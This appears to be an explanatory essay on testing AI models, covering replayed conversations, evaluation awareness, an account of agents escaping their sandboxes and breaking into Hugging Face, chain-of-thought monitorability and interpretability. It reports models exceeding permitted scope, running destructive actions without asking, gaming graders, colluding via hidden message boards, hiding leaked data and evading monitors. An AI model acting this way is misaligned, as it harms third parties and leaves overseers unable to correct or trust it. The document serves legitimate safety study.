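The largest error was in the forecast for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real service, and estimated that with a perfect replica the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. So a test with the right prompts can still be misleading if the tools around the model behave differently from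 those in the real service.

This problem is worse for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks. An agent edits files and sends requests to other computers, so a faithful replay requires those files and computers to be in their original state. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the tools' responses. A judge model that saw a real and a simulated run side by side at first mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator a copy of the original code and records of past tool responses, among other aids, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

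Replaying conversations can still miss rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of including one.

### One model testing another

People can write and read only so many test conversations, so developers have begun to automate the work. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a tool in which one AI agent tests another model. A researcher gives the agent an instruction describing what to explore. The agent then holds a multi-turn conversation with the model, including simulated users and tools, and the program scores and summarises what the model did. Anthropic says a researcher can test an idea about a model's behaviour with only minutes of hands-on work.

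Anthropic ran its tool Petri on 14 leading models with 111 seed instructions. In the resulting conversations, models deceived on their own initiative, tried to undermine oversight, blew the whistle and cooperated with people who wanted to misuse them. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the conversations more realistic, so that models would be less likely to recognise them as tests.

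A transcript of a model deceiving someone shows that the model can deceive. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the seed instructions aren't a random sample of real requests and the auditing agent may steer a conversation towards trouble. An audit that finds no bad behaviour is harder to interpret, since either the model behaves well or the auditor didn't think of the right situation.

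OpenAI has also run automated audits of its replayed conversations to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet listed. Williams and colleagues found that such an audit would have detected calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before that model's release. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, the behaviour was fairly common, and they ran the audit after it was already known. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later family of models, reports that a similar audit of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of them, found no new kind of misbehaviour in replayed ChatGPT conversations.

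### When a model recognises a test

A model can also behave differently because it recognises that someone is testing it. Williams and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was facing a test of its alignment, and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the work.

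| Measure | Real use | Replayed conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy judges it to be a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, 0% in ability tests |
| Metagaming in the reasoning | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The figures in the first row show that GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use when asked, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. They don't show that it noticed without being asked. The other two rows come closer to showing this, but they count only what the model wrote down.

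The 3/n limit can be far too low if a model recognises tests. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of 10,000 trials. Only the other 100 trials show how it behaves in use, so a clean result gives a limit of 3%, not 0.03%. That allows up to 300,000 failures in 10 million uses. If the model recognises every trial, a clean result gives no limit. Testers usually can't tell which trials a model recognised, so they don't know which n to use.

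Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. OpenAI's system card points out that a model may act carelessly if it believes that nothing in the test is real. The test would then make the model look worse than it is.

The evidence on newer models is mixed. OpenAI found slightly more metagaming in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5 when both used the same reasoning effort. But Apollo Research, a safety group with early access, found that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote much less often that it was being tested, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. It may have recognised fewer tests, or recognised them without writing so. Counting written statements can't distinguish these possibilities, but researchers can also look for signs of recognition inside the network.

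Replayed conversations avoid much of the problem because they began as real conversations. On all three measures, the rates they produced were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. But they can't replace every conventional test, because developers also want to know what a model does in dangerous situations that rarely come up in ordinary conversation.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit flaws in software. Agents running on those models escaped the isolated computers meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two assessments of GPT-5.6 Sol had appeared shortly before.

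METR (2026) concentrated on GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities, which it considered a more important limit on catastrophic loss of control in current models than alignment. It knew that the model sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR called the detection of this behaviour "a reassuring sign" about OpenAI's ability to catch catastrophic misalignment, because it suggested the company would also detect worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking.

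OpenAI's system card, which followed on 9 July, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol could find vulnerabilities but had not managed in tests to carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself. It said the model went beyond what users wanted more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. In one case inside the company, the model couldn't find three virtual machines it had permission to delete, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking.

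Two days later, agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents reached dozens of servers, obtained a limited amount of private data, and later gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

It would be unfair to treat this simply as a failed forecast, because neither assessment covered the model mainly responsible, an unreleased research model of about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, repeating one step of the attack and copying some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI had also switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. It later found that a model's tendency to compromise computer systems during this test could fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The system card, which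 forecast behaviour after release, may therefore have been right about the product, but the harm happened earlier, during testing.

The agents were also supposed to work separately, as the 3/n limit requires, but they found ways to leave messages for one another, so each could use what the others discovered. However many tests agents pass while working alone, the results don't establish any limit on what agents will do once they can cooperate.

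Some earlier results pointed towards trouble. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. The system card had already reported a good deal of metagaming in tests with impossible coding tasks. A tester who put these facts together might have decided to study what agents do when they are stuck, but would have needed a lot of imagination to predict a break-in at another company.

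Thinking about the test made the agents' behaviour worse. Most of them had already obtained the required answer by cheating, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI's grader would also check whether they had found it in the intended way. Because of this, many went on attacking Hugging Face for days.

Weeks earlier, in late May, an internal OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI closed the security holes it knew about and resumed the tests without the monitors it used elsewhere to read models' reasoning. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. METR's reassurance was about whether OpenAI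 would detect bad tendencies, but in this case one team's detection was not enough to stop them.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In September, OpenAI shelved its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because internal tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model sometimes went beyond the task it was permitted to do without checking with the user, and did not always report its actions truthfully. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

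The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not identify. Jain also described a trade-off, which Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains. The new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to reduce its effort when a task became difficult, but OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised actions. Persistence had also been part of the problem in July, so by September the testers had good reason to look for its side effects.

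The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had found a similar pattern in the previous version, GPT-6 Astra. Mint reports that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks on a software supply chain, the outside code that other programs rely on. The attacks were simulated, so the rates may not match those in real use. Comparing models under the same conditions is more informative than the rates alone, because a flaw in the simulation will often affect all the models. This does not hold if one model is better at recognising that it is in a simulation.

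Tests are better at revealing a fault than at ruling one out. One confirmed case of deception shows that a model can deceive, whereas 10,000 clean trials only put an upper bound on how often it is likely to do so under similar conditions. OpenAI therefore had stronger grounds for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra than a clean result would have given it for declaring the model safe. But the tests don't establish how often the model would have deceived its users, and because OpenAI cancelled the release, it can't check the test results against public use.

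## Reading a system's own account of its reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a model deletes the wrong files during a test, a developer might learn why from the reasoning it wrote beforehand. Someone reading that reasoning as it was written might also have seen the plan in time to stop it. Both uses depend on the text at least partly reflecting how the model reaches its decisions.

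### The text as working memory

An ordinary transformer runs its layers once, from first to last, to produce each token. Each layer can use results only from the layers below it, including their results for earlier tokens. A calculation that needs more consecutive steps than the layers can fit can't finish in one pass. The model can get round this limit by writing down intermediate results, because each token it produces is fed into the first layer on the next pass.

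Suppose a model can do five steps per pass, and a problem takes 40 steps, each depending on the one before. The model needs eight passes, so it must write at least seven intermediate results before the answer, and that text is part of the computation. If the model has memorised the answer, it doesn't need to write any steps, and the reasoning it does write may have no effect on the answer.

Researchers can test whether a model uses its written reasoning to reach its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Claude models that cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same when the second half is removed, it didn't depend on that half. If an inserted mistake carries through to the answer, the answer depended on the text. If paraphrasing changes the answer, that suggests the exact wording mattered in a way a reader might miss.

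Even when the model needs the text to reach its answer, the text need not describe the real cause of that answer. Pretraining teaches a network to produce explanations like those people write, and people often explain their decisions after making them. Reinforcement learning usually scores the final answer, so it reinforces any reasoning that leads to a high score, whether or not it is accurate. A model can add two numbers by one method and, when asked how, describe a different method taught in schools.

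### Planting a hint

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what caused the answer. They usually don't know the cause, so some experiments supply one. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a version in which researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then ask the question again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C, an option picked at random from those the model didn't choose. When the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor.

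Suppose the model switches its answer to C on 200 questions out of 1,000 and mentions the professor in 60 of those cases, for a score of 30%. In the other 140 cases, it argues for C as if it had worked out the answer from the question alone. The score excludes the 800 questions on which the hint didn't change the answer to C.

Some of the switches may also be accidental, because a model's answers vary. If the model would have switched to C on 20 of the 1,000 questions without any hint, then the professor didn't cause about 20 of the 200 switches. A perfectly faithful model would not mention the professor in its reasoning in those cases, so it would score about 90%.

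*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects to the scoring method. It argues that a model can mention a hint that had no influence on its reasoning, and that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to look harder at C, and the argument it then writes might determine its answer. That argument would be a real but partial cause of the answer. This is a fair objection to calling such reasoning fabricated, but someone who wants to know whether an outside opinion swayed the model still needs that information, which the reasoning leaves out. The paper's experiments also used small models, with roughly 3 to 8 billion weights.

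Training a model to reason seems to make its account of its reasoning more faithful. According to *Lie to Me*, an earlier comparison found that three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1) were substantially more faithful than models without such training. But that comparison used only one type of hint and one set of questions, and other work suggests that faithfulness depends on the task as well as the model.

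### Measuring monitorability

A developer may not need a complete account of what caused a model's behaviour. To stop a model from cheating, for example, the developer only needs to be able to tell that it is cheating. Researchers use the term monitorability for how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its written reasoning and actions. A chain of thought that contains nothing false can still be hard to monitor if it omits the fact the observer needs.

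OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures monitorability with tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. One model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The researchers already have a way to establish the right answer. The questions include whether a planted hint influenced the result, which steps the model took on a problem with few valid solutions, and whether it cheated on a programming task.

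The score, called g-mean², is the share of cheating that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of honest work that it clears. This product is the square of the two rates' geometric mean. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything as cheating catches every case but clears no honest work, so it scores 0. Deciding by coin toss scores 0.25.

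The researchers also vary whether the monitor sees only the reasoning, only the actions and final output, or all of these. Guan and colleagues found that scores generally rise as the reasoning gets longer, and that monitors do much better with the reasoning than with the actions alone. Actions often reveal highly destructive behaviour. They are less useful for detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, because a deliberate mistake looks much like an accidental one.

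### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

By this measure, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI compared it with. Astra scored lower at most lengths of reasoning, usually even when the monitor could also see its actions. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter reasoning, which was more often empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed when the two models wrote reasoning of equal length.

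It remained on two tests, one about destructive actions and one in which a patient's opinion accompanied a health question. Planted information shifted Astra's answers, but in its reasoning Astra gave what looked like independent grounds for them, much as in the hint experiments. The wording had also become less direct in some cases. On impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a way round the rules as ordinary code organisation, while Sol more openly described bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't regard this as proof that Astra was deliberately hiding anything.

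Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but in one test this was because Astra was worse at hiding a leak, not because it was less willing to hide it. Both models had instructions to leak confidential figures secretly. Sol used subtle methods such as acrostics, while Astra usually put the figures in conspicuous coded comments.

The shorter reasoning fits the idea of text as working memory, because Astra can do much more without writing anything down. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that the length of task it can complete without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. When Astra completes a task this way, a monitor that relies on written reasoning has no text to check.

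Astra can also control what its reasoning looks like. In one set of tests, researchers give a model a problem along with an instruction about its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or writing only in lower case. For reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. The comparison uses reasoning of similar length because longer reasoning is harder to control.

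In one published example, Astra was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. It filled its reasoning with sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer. That reasoning shows nothing about where the answer came from, but the question only required Astra to remember a name. In another example, Astra solved a physics problem while alternating capital and small letters, and all the equations it used are legible in its reasoning.

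These examples are consistent with OpenAI's view that Astra can't yet use steganography, which here means hiding reasoning it needs inside ordinary, unrelated text. If that is right, a monitor should still be able to detect plans that are too complicated for Astra to carry out without writing out its reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* calls OpenAI's claim unjustified. The objection has some force, because a failure to find hidden reasoning may mean only that it was well hidden. The evidence would be stronger if, on hard problems, Astra's accuracy fell to the level it reaches without written reasoning whenever it had to write about something else.

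When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded. Most of the worrying evidence comes from such tests, which show what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do. In other tests, OpenAI found Astra more likely than Sol to respect security and safety limits, which is a large part of why the company released it.

Even a system's frank reasoning may not be enough to predict what it will do. The UK AI Security Institute examined some of the simulated runs in which Astra was most likely to attack unauthorised targets. It found that Astra's reasoning considered the permitted scope in every run examined, but that Astra often exceeded it. A monitor reading that reasoning could have seen that Astra was considering the scope, but not whether it would stay within it.

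Astra also frequently considered whether it was in a simulation. The institute doesn't know whether this affected what Astra did. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the targets are fake, the results are much weaker evidence of how it would act towards real systems. But in earlier security incidents, models from other companies went out of scope after wrongly writing that parts of a real environment were simulated. A model might therefore write "this is fake" even if it would have acted the same way without that belief.

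### Claude's reasoning

In one test, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview the start of a task in which an AI had already taken small actions to compromise research, and let the model continue. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reports that a later version of the model continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its output was unfaithful to its reasoning 65% of the time, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet 4.6, according to Natural 20's *Anthropic used the forbidden technique to train Mythos*.

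If the 65% applies to that later version, Mythos Preview combined sabotage with a misleading output in about 4.6% of all cases, and Opus 4.6 in about 0.15%. The researchers could identify a mismatch because the reasoning differed from the output, so in these cases the reasoning contained information that was missing from the output. This is at least partly evidence against Natural 20's interpretation of the figure, which is that the model can act badly without exposing its real reasoning. The 65% is a good reason to read the chain of thought, but it doesn't measure how often the reasoning itself left something out.

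Some evidence of such omissions comes from AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, which describes moments in training when Mythos Preview considered how it would be graded but left this out of its written reasoning. At least one case involved deliberate concealment.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. TheZvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* notes that Anthropic found stronger covert capabilities in the model but did not think them strong enough to overturn its safety argument. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, more often than any other recent Claude model, Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

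Apollo Research found suspicions of being tested in 41.1% of Astra's samples and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same reasoning effort. These percentages cover only what the models wrote down. Because Astra leaves more out of its written reasoning, it may recognise tests more often than its percentage indicates.

### Keeping the reasoning out of the reward

If a developer penalises a model in training for cheating described in its reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by not writing about it.

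A model might be trained on a coding task that is impossible to complete honestly, with a reward of 1 for passing the tests and a penalty of 1 if a monitor finds cheating in its reasoning. An honest attempt fails and earns 0. Cheating openly in the reasoning also earns 0, because the penalty cancels the reward, while cheating silently, without revealing it in the reasoning, earns 1. Training will therefore reinforce silent cheating if the model ever tries it. A larger penalty would lower the reward for open cheating but leave the reward for silent cheating at 1. Once the model cheats silently, the developer also loses the evidence that had revealed the problem.

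Many safety researchers therefore want developers to leave the chain of thought out of the reward, but it can get in by mistake. AISTR reports that in about 8% of the reinforcement learning for Mythos Preview, the code that calculated rewards accidentally had access to the chain of thought. Anthropic was unsure how large the effect was. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that such accidents make it harder to judge current models. Developers may miss misbehaviour, or mistake it for an honest error because the reasoning was misleading. If they then use these models' reasoning to start training later ones, the later models may partly inherit the habit of misleading reasoning.

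Redwood Research adds that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on reading the chain of thought, so protecting it was not a top priority for Anthropic. The accidents matter more for a company that depends on such monitoring, as OpenAI does. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes keeping the chain of thought monitorable as a core goal of its research.

But OpenAI's experience suggests that leaving the reasoning out of the reward may not be enough. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did no significant direct grading of Astra's reasoning during training, yet the model's control over its reasoning rose markedly during reinforcement learning. The company is still investigating why. Over the same period, Astra became able to do more without written reasoning. That change may be hard to prevent, because training for greater ability often produces a model that needs fewer written steps.

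A change in architecture could have a similar effect. A network with recurrent depth runs some of its layers more than once before it produces a token, so it can carry out more reasoning steps without writing them down. *Astra is hard to monitor* discusses OpenAI's use of this technique and suggests that some people have read too much into it. OpenAI is quite confident that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

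OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has written that "our ability to rely on CoT [chain-of-thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing". OpenAI says it will accept this decline only up to a limit, unless there are new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. It is looking for training methods that encourage readable reasoning without rewarding concealment, and is exploring ways to monitor activations instead of text. It says it is uncertain whether any of this will work.

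### Asking a model what is happening inside it

A developer can also ask a model directly about its internal state, but the answer is hard to check. A model trained on human writing can describe having a thought whether or not anything inside it corresponds to the description.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic dealt with this by creating the internal state himself. His method resembles the hint experiments, except that he planted the cause inside the network. He added a direction representing a concept to the model's activations, as with persona vectors, then asked the model whether it noticed an inserted thought and what the thought was about. The most capable models sometimes noticed and named the concept, but not reliably.

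Naming the inserted concept is weak evidence on its own. Inserting the concept of the sea, for example, makes a model more likely to write about the sea, so a model that always reports an inserted thought will often name the right one. The experiment needs trials with nothing inserted, to measure how often the model reports a thought anyway. It also needs unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, asked while the concept is inserted, to check whether the insertion makes the model more likely to say yes to anything. A model that passes both checks has reported something about its activations that could not be inferred from the conversation.

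That still falls short of explaining a decision. An inserted concept is an artificial disturbance, and a model might detect that something is unusual without having any general ability to report why it chose one answer over another. Self-reports are also less reliable as warnings when the state they are meant to reveal is rare. Suppose a model has a hidden aim in 100 of 100,000 conversations, reports it 30% of the time when asked, and falsely reports a hidden aim in 1% of the remaining conversations. It will give 30 true reports and 999 false ones, so only about 3% of its reports of a hidden aim will be true.

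## Reading the computation inside a network

A developer who can't rely on a model's account of its reasoning can examine the network itself and try to work out what method its weights implement. Researchers call this mechanistic interpretability. They have explained a few small networks almost completely, and parts of large ones.

### A network that adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. In this arithmetic, numbers wrap around to 0 after 112, like hours on a clock, so 50 + 80 gives 130 − 113 = 17.

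The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of the training pairs right but did badly on the rest, so it had only memorised answers. After around 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking".

The trained network turns each number into an angle. Take a whole number k and let w = 2πk/113. The number a then corresponds to the angle wa. Adding 113 to a number turns the angle through exactly k full circles, which leaves it where it was, so 130 and 17 have the same angle. The first weights convert a and b into the sines and cosines of their angles. The middle of the network then adds the angles, using two identities from school trigonometry:

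cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The last weights give every possible answer c a score, using a third identity:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the network can store them as weights. The score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer.

One value of k isn't enough, because some wrong answers come very close to 1. The network used five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows the scores of three possible answers to 50 + 80, giving all five waves equal weight. (The real network weights them somewhat differently.)

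| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

With only the k = 14 wave, 25 would score 0.998 and be almost impossible to tell from 17. The other four waves separate them, because all five peak together only at the right answer.

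Nanda and colleagues first suspected that the network used this method when they saw regular waves in its weights and activations. To test this, they replaced the network's output scores with a weighted sum of the five waves. This sum accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores. The loss on pairs outside the training data fell from 0.00000024 to 0.000000047, so the missing 5% probably wasn't helping the network. They also found that the network did no better than guessing when they deleted the five frequencies it relied on, but slightly better than before when they deleted the other 95% of frequencies.

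The algorithm was more useful for explaining the network's sudden improvement during training than for predicting its answers, since a computer can run all 12,769 inputs in moments. Nanda and colleagues measured the loss throughout training with only the five frequencies present, and again with only those five removed. Both measures changed smoothly before the network's accuracy jumped. The network had gradually developed the circular method alongside its memorised answers, and the jump came later, while a pressure towards small weights was removing what it had memorised. Someone tracking these measures could have predicted the jump, but the researchers knew which frequencies to track only because they had already analysed the finished network.

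An explanation of one network may not apply to another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, a 2025 paper on the same task, describes earlier findings that networks can learn different mechanisms under different training settings. Simple networks without attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text, used every available frequency, which would be 56 for addition modulo 113.

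The tools a researcher chooses can also make a tidy method look messy. Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use all frequencies at once, which suggested a much less readable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that the networks had learned to multiply by adding exponents on a circle. Modulo 7, for instance, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 2 equal to 3², 6 to 3³ and 5 to 3⁵. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents 2 and 3 to get 3⁵, which is 5. This matches the ordinary product, 12, because 12 is 5 more than 7. Researchers had been looking for waves in the numbers themselves. When they looked for waves in the exponents instead, only a few frequencies stood out.

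### Neurons that respond to several things

Nanda and colleagues knew what task their network performed, could try every input, and recognised the sines. A researcher studying a language model has none of these advantages. The obvious place to start is its neurons, the individual units in its layers. If one neuron responded only to dogs and another only to French, a person could list what each detects and then see how they connect.

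Early results were discouraging. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and have found many in language models too. The leading explanation was the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons.

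Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. The activations of the two neurons can be plotted as a point on a page. Suppose each concept has its own direction on the page, with the five directions spaced 72 degrees apart. The reading for a concept is how far the point lies along that concept's direction. When only the first concept is present, the reading is 1 for that concept, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two, so a threshold of 0.5 identifies the right concept.

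If the first and third concepts are present together, their directions add up to a point along the direction of the second. The reading is then 0.62 for the second concept, which is absent, and only 0.19 for each of the two that are present. The arrangement therefore works only if concepts rarely occur together. That is plausible for language, because any one sentence involves very few of the things people write about. With thousands of neurons, there is also room for far more directions that barely interfere with one another.

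If the hypothesis is right, each neuron helps represent several concepts, so looking at one neuron at a time is the wrong approach. Researchers would first have to recover the directions.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to find these directions. It takes a list of activations x from the model and computes a longer list f of feature strengths, most of which should be zero. It then tries to rebuild x from f:

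f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W₂ is the direction for one feature. Training adjusts the weights and constants to lower this loss:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises a poor copy. The second penalises the total strength of the features, with a weight λ that the designer chooses.

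The example with two neurons and five concepts shows why the second term is needed. When the first concept is present alone, x is the point (1, 0). One perfect copy uses the first direction at strength 1. Another uses the two neighbouring directions at strength 1.62 each, which also add up to (1, 0). With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.10 for the first copy and 0.32 for the second, so training favours the first, which uses only one feature. Designers usually fix the length of each direction at 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by using long directions and tiny strengths.

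The result depends on the designer's choice of λ and the length of f. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a worse copy, and the features don't explain whatever the copy leaves out. A short list might have one feature for cars where a longer one has separate features for sports cars and taxis. The features don't come with names, so researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guess what it stands for. They then strengthen or remove the feature to see whether the model's output changes as they expect.

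### Tracing a single answer

A list of features shows what a network is representing at one point but not how it computed that representation. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a way to trace the steps behind one answer, and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained replacement layers, also called transcoders. A transcoder takes the input to a layer of neurons and predicts the layer's output using a small number of features, whereas a sparse autoencoder reproduces the activations it is given.

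To study one prompt, they replaced the model's neurons with these layers. They kept the attention patterns fixed as they were in the original model on that prompt, and added a correction wherever the replacement layers were wrong, so that the output exactly matched the original. Under these conditions, one feature's direct effect on a later one is its activation multiplied by a fixed weight. Suppose a feature that makes the output "Austin" more likely receives 3 × 0.5 from a feature for Texas, 2 × 1 from one for capital cities, and 0.5 from the corrections. Its total is 4, and without the Texas feature it would be 2.5. An attribution graph is a diagram of these effects that leaves out the small ones.

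In their best-known example, the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to favour "Austin". The graph also connected Dallas directly to Austin, so the model seemed to use a memorised association as well as working out the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features in the original model with those for California, its answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step, because the swap should not have changed the answer in this way if the model relied only on the association between Dallas and Austin. The model took both steps without writing out the intermediate one.

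Another graph showed how the model added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the total roughly, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. If the rough estimate puts the total between 88 and 97, for example, the only possible answer is 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described adding the units and carrying the one. This explanation didn't match the method in the graph, and nothing in the model's training had required it to.

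Lindsey and colleagues said that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They had chosen the prompts themselves, so the share might differ for ordinary requests. Even a successful graph is incomplete. It can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another, because the method holds attention fixed. It also includes corrections, which stand for computation that nobody has described.

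It also isn't clear how much of a graph's clarity comes from the replacement layers. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the model's own neurons to trace how it answers the same kind of question about cities, states and capitals. They found small sets of neurons that represented the step from a city to its state, and could change the model's output by adjusting them. On a test of whether verbs agree with their subjects, a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the model's behaviour. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many transcoder features closely match single neurons. The remaining features vary when researchers retrain the transcoder from a different random start, so some may reflect the transcoder more than the model. But they include many recognisable concepts that no single neuron represents.

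### Turning activations into words

Newer tools try to describe a network's activations in ordinary language. One of them, LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, trains a second language model to answer questions about the activations. To get training data, researchers give the first model a known instruction, such as one to adopt a certain persona, and record its activations. After training, they can ask the second model about activations whose meaning they don't know. This is much quicker than labelling thousands of features, and one answer can describe an idea that no single feature represents.

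The second model may guess its answer from the text the first model is processing. Activations contain a good deal of information about that text, so the second model could work out that the text is about a bank robbery and say that the first model is thinking about crime. To rule this out, researchers need cases where the right answer can't be inferred from the text. For instance, they can train the first model not to reveal a secret word. A second model that recovers secret words could still be wrong about a hidden motive that nobody planted.

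In July 2026 Anthropic published a tool that doesn't need a second model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, like the J in the argument about subliminal learning. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the activations there would affect the activations at the end of the network, both for the current token and for later ones. They averaged these slopes over a thousand prompts to get one table, J. To read a set of activations h, the lens computes:

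lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

W is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The most probable tokens are the ones h would tend to make the model write, now or later.

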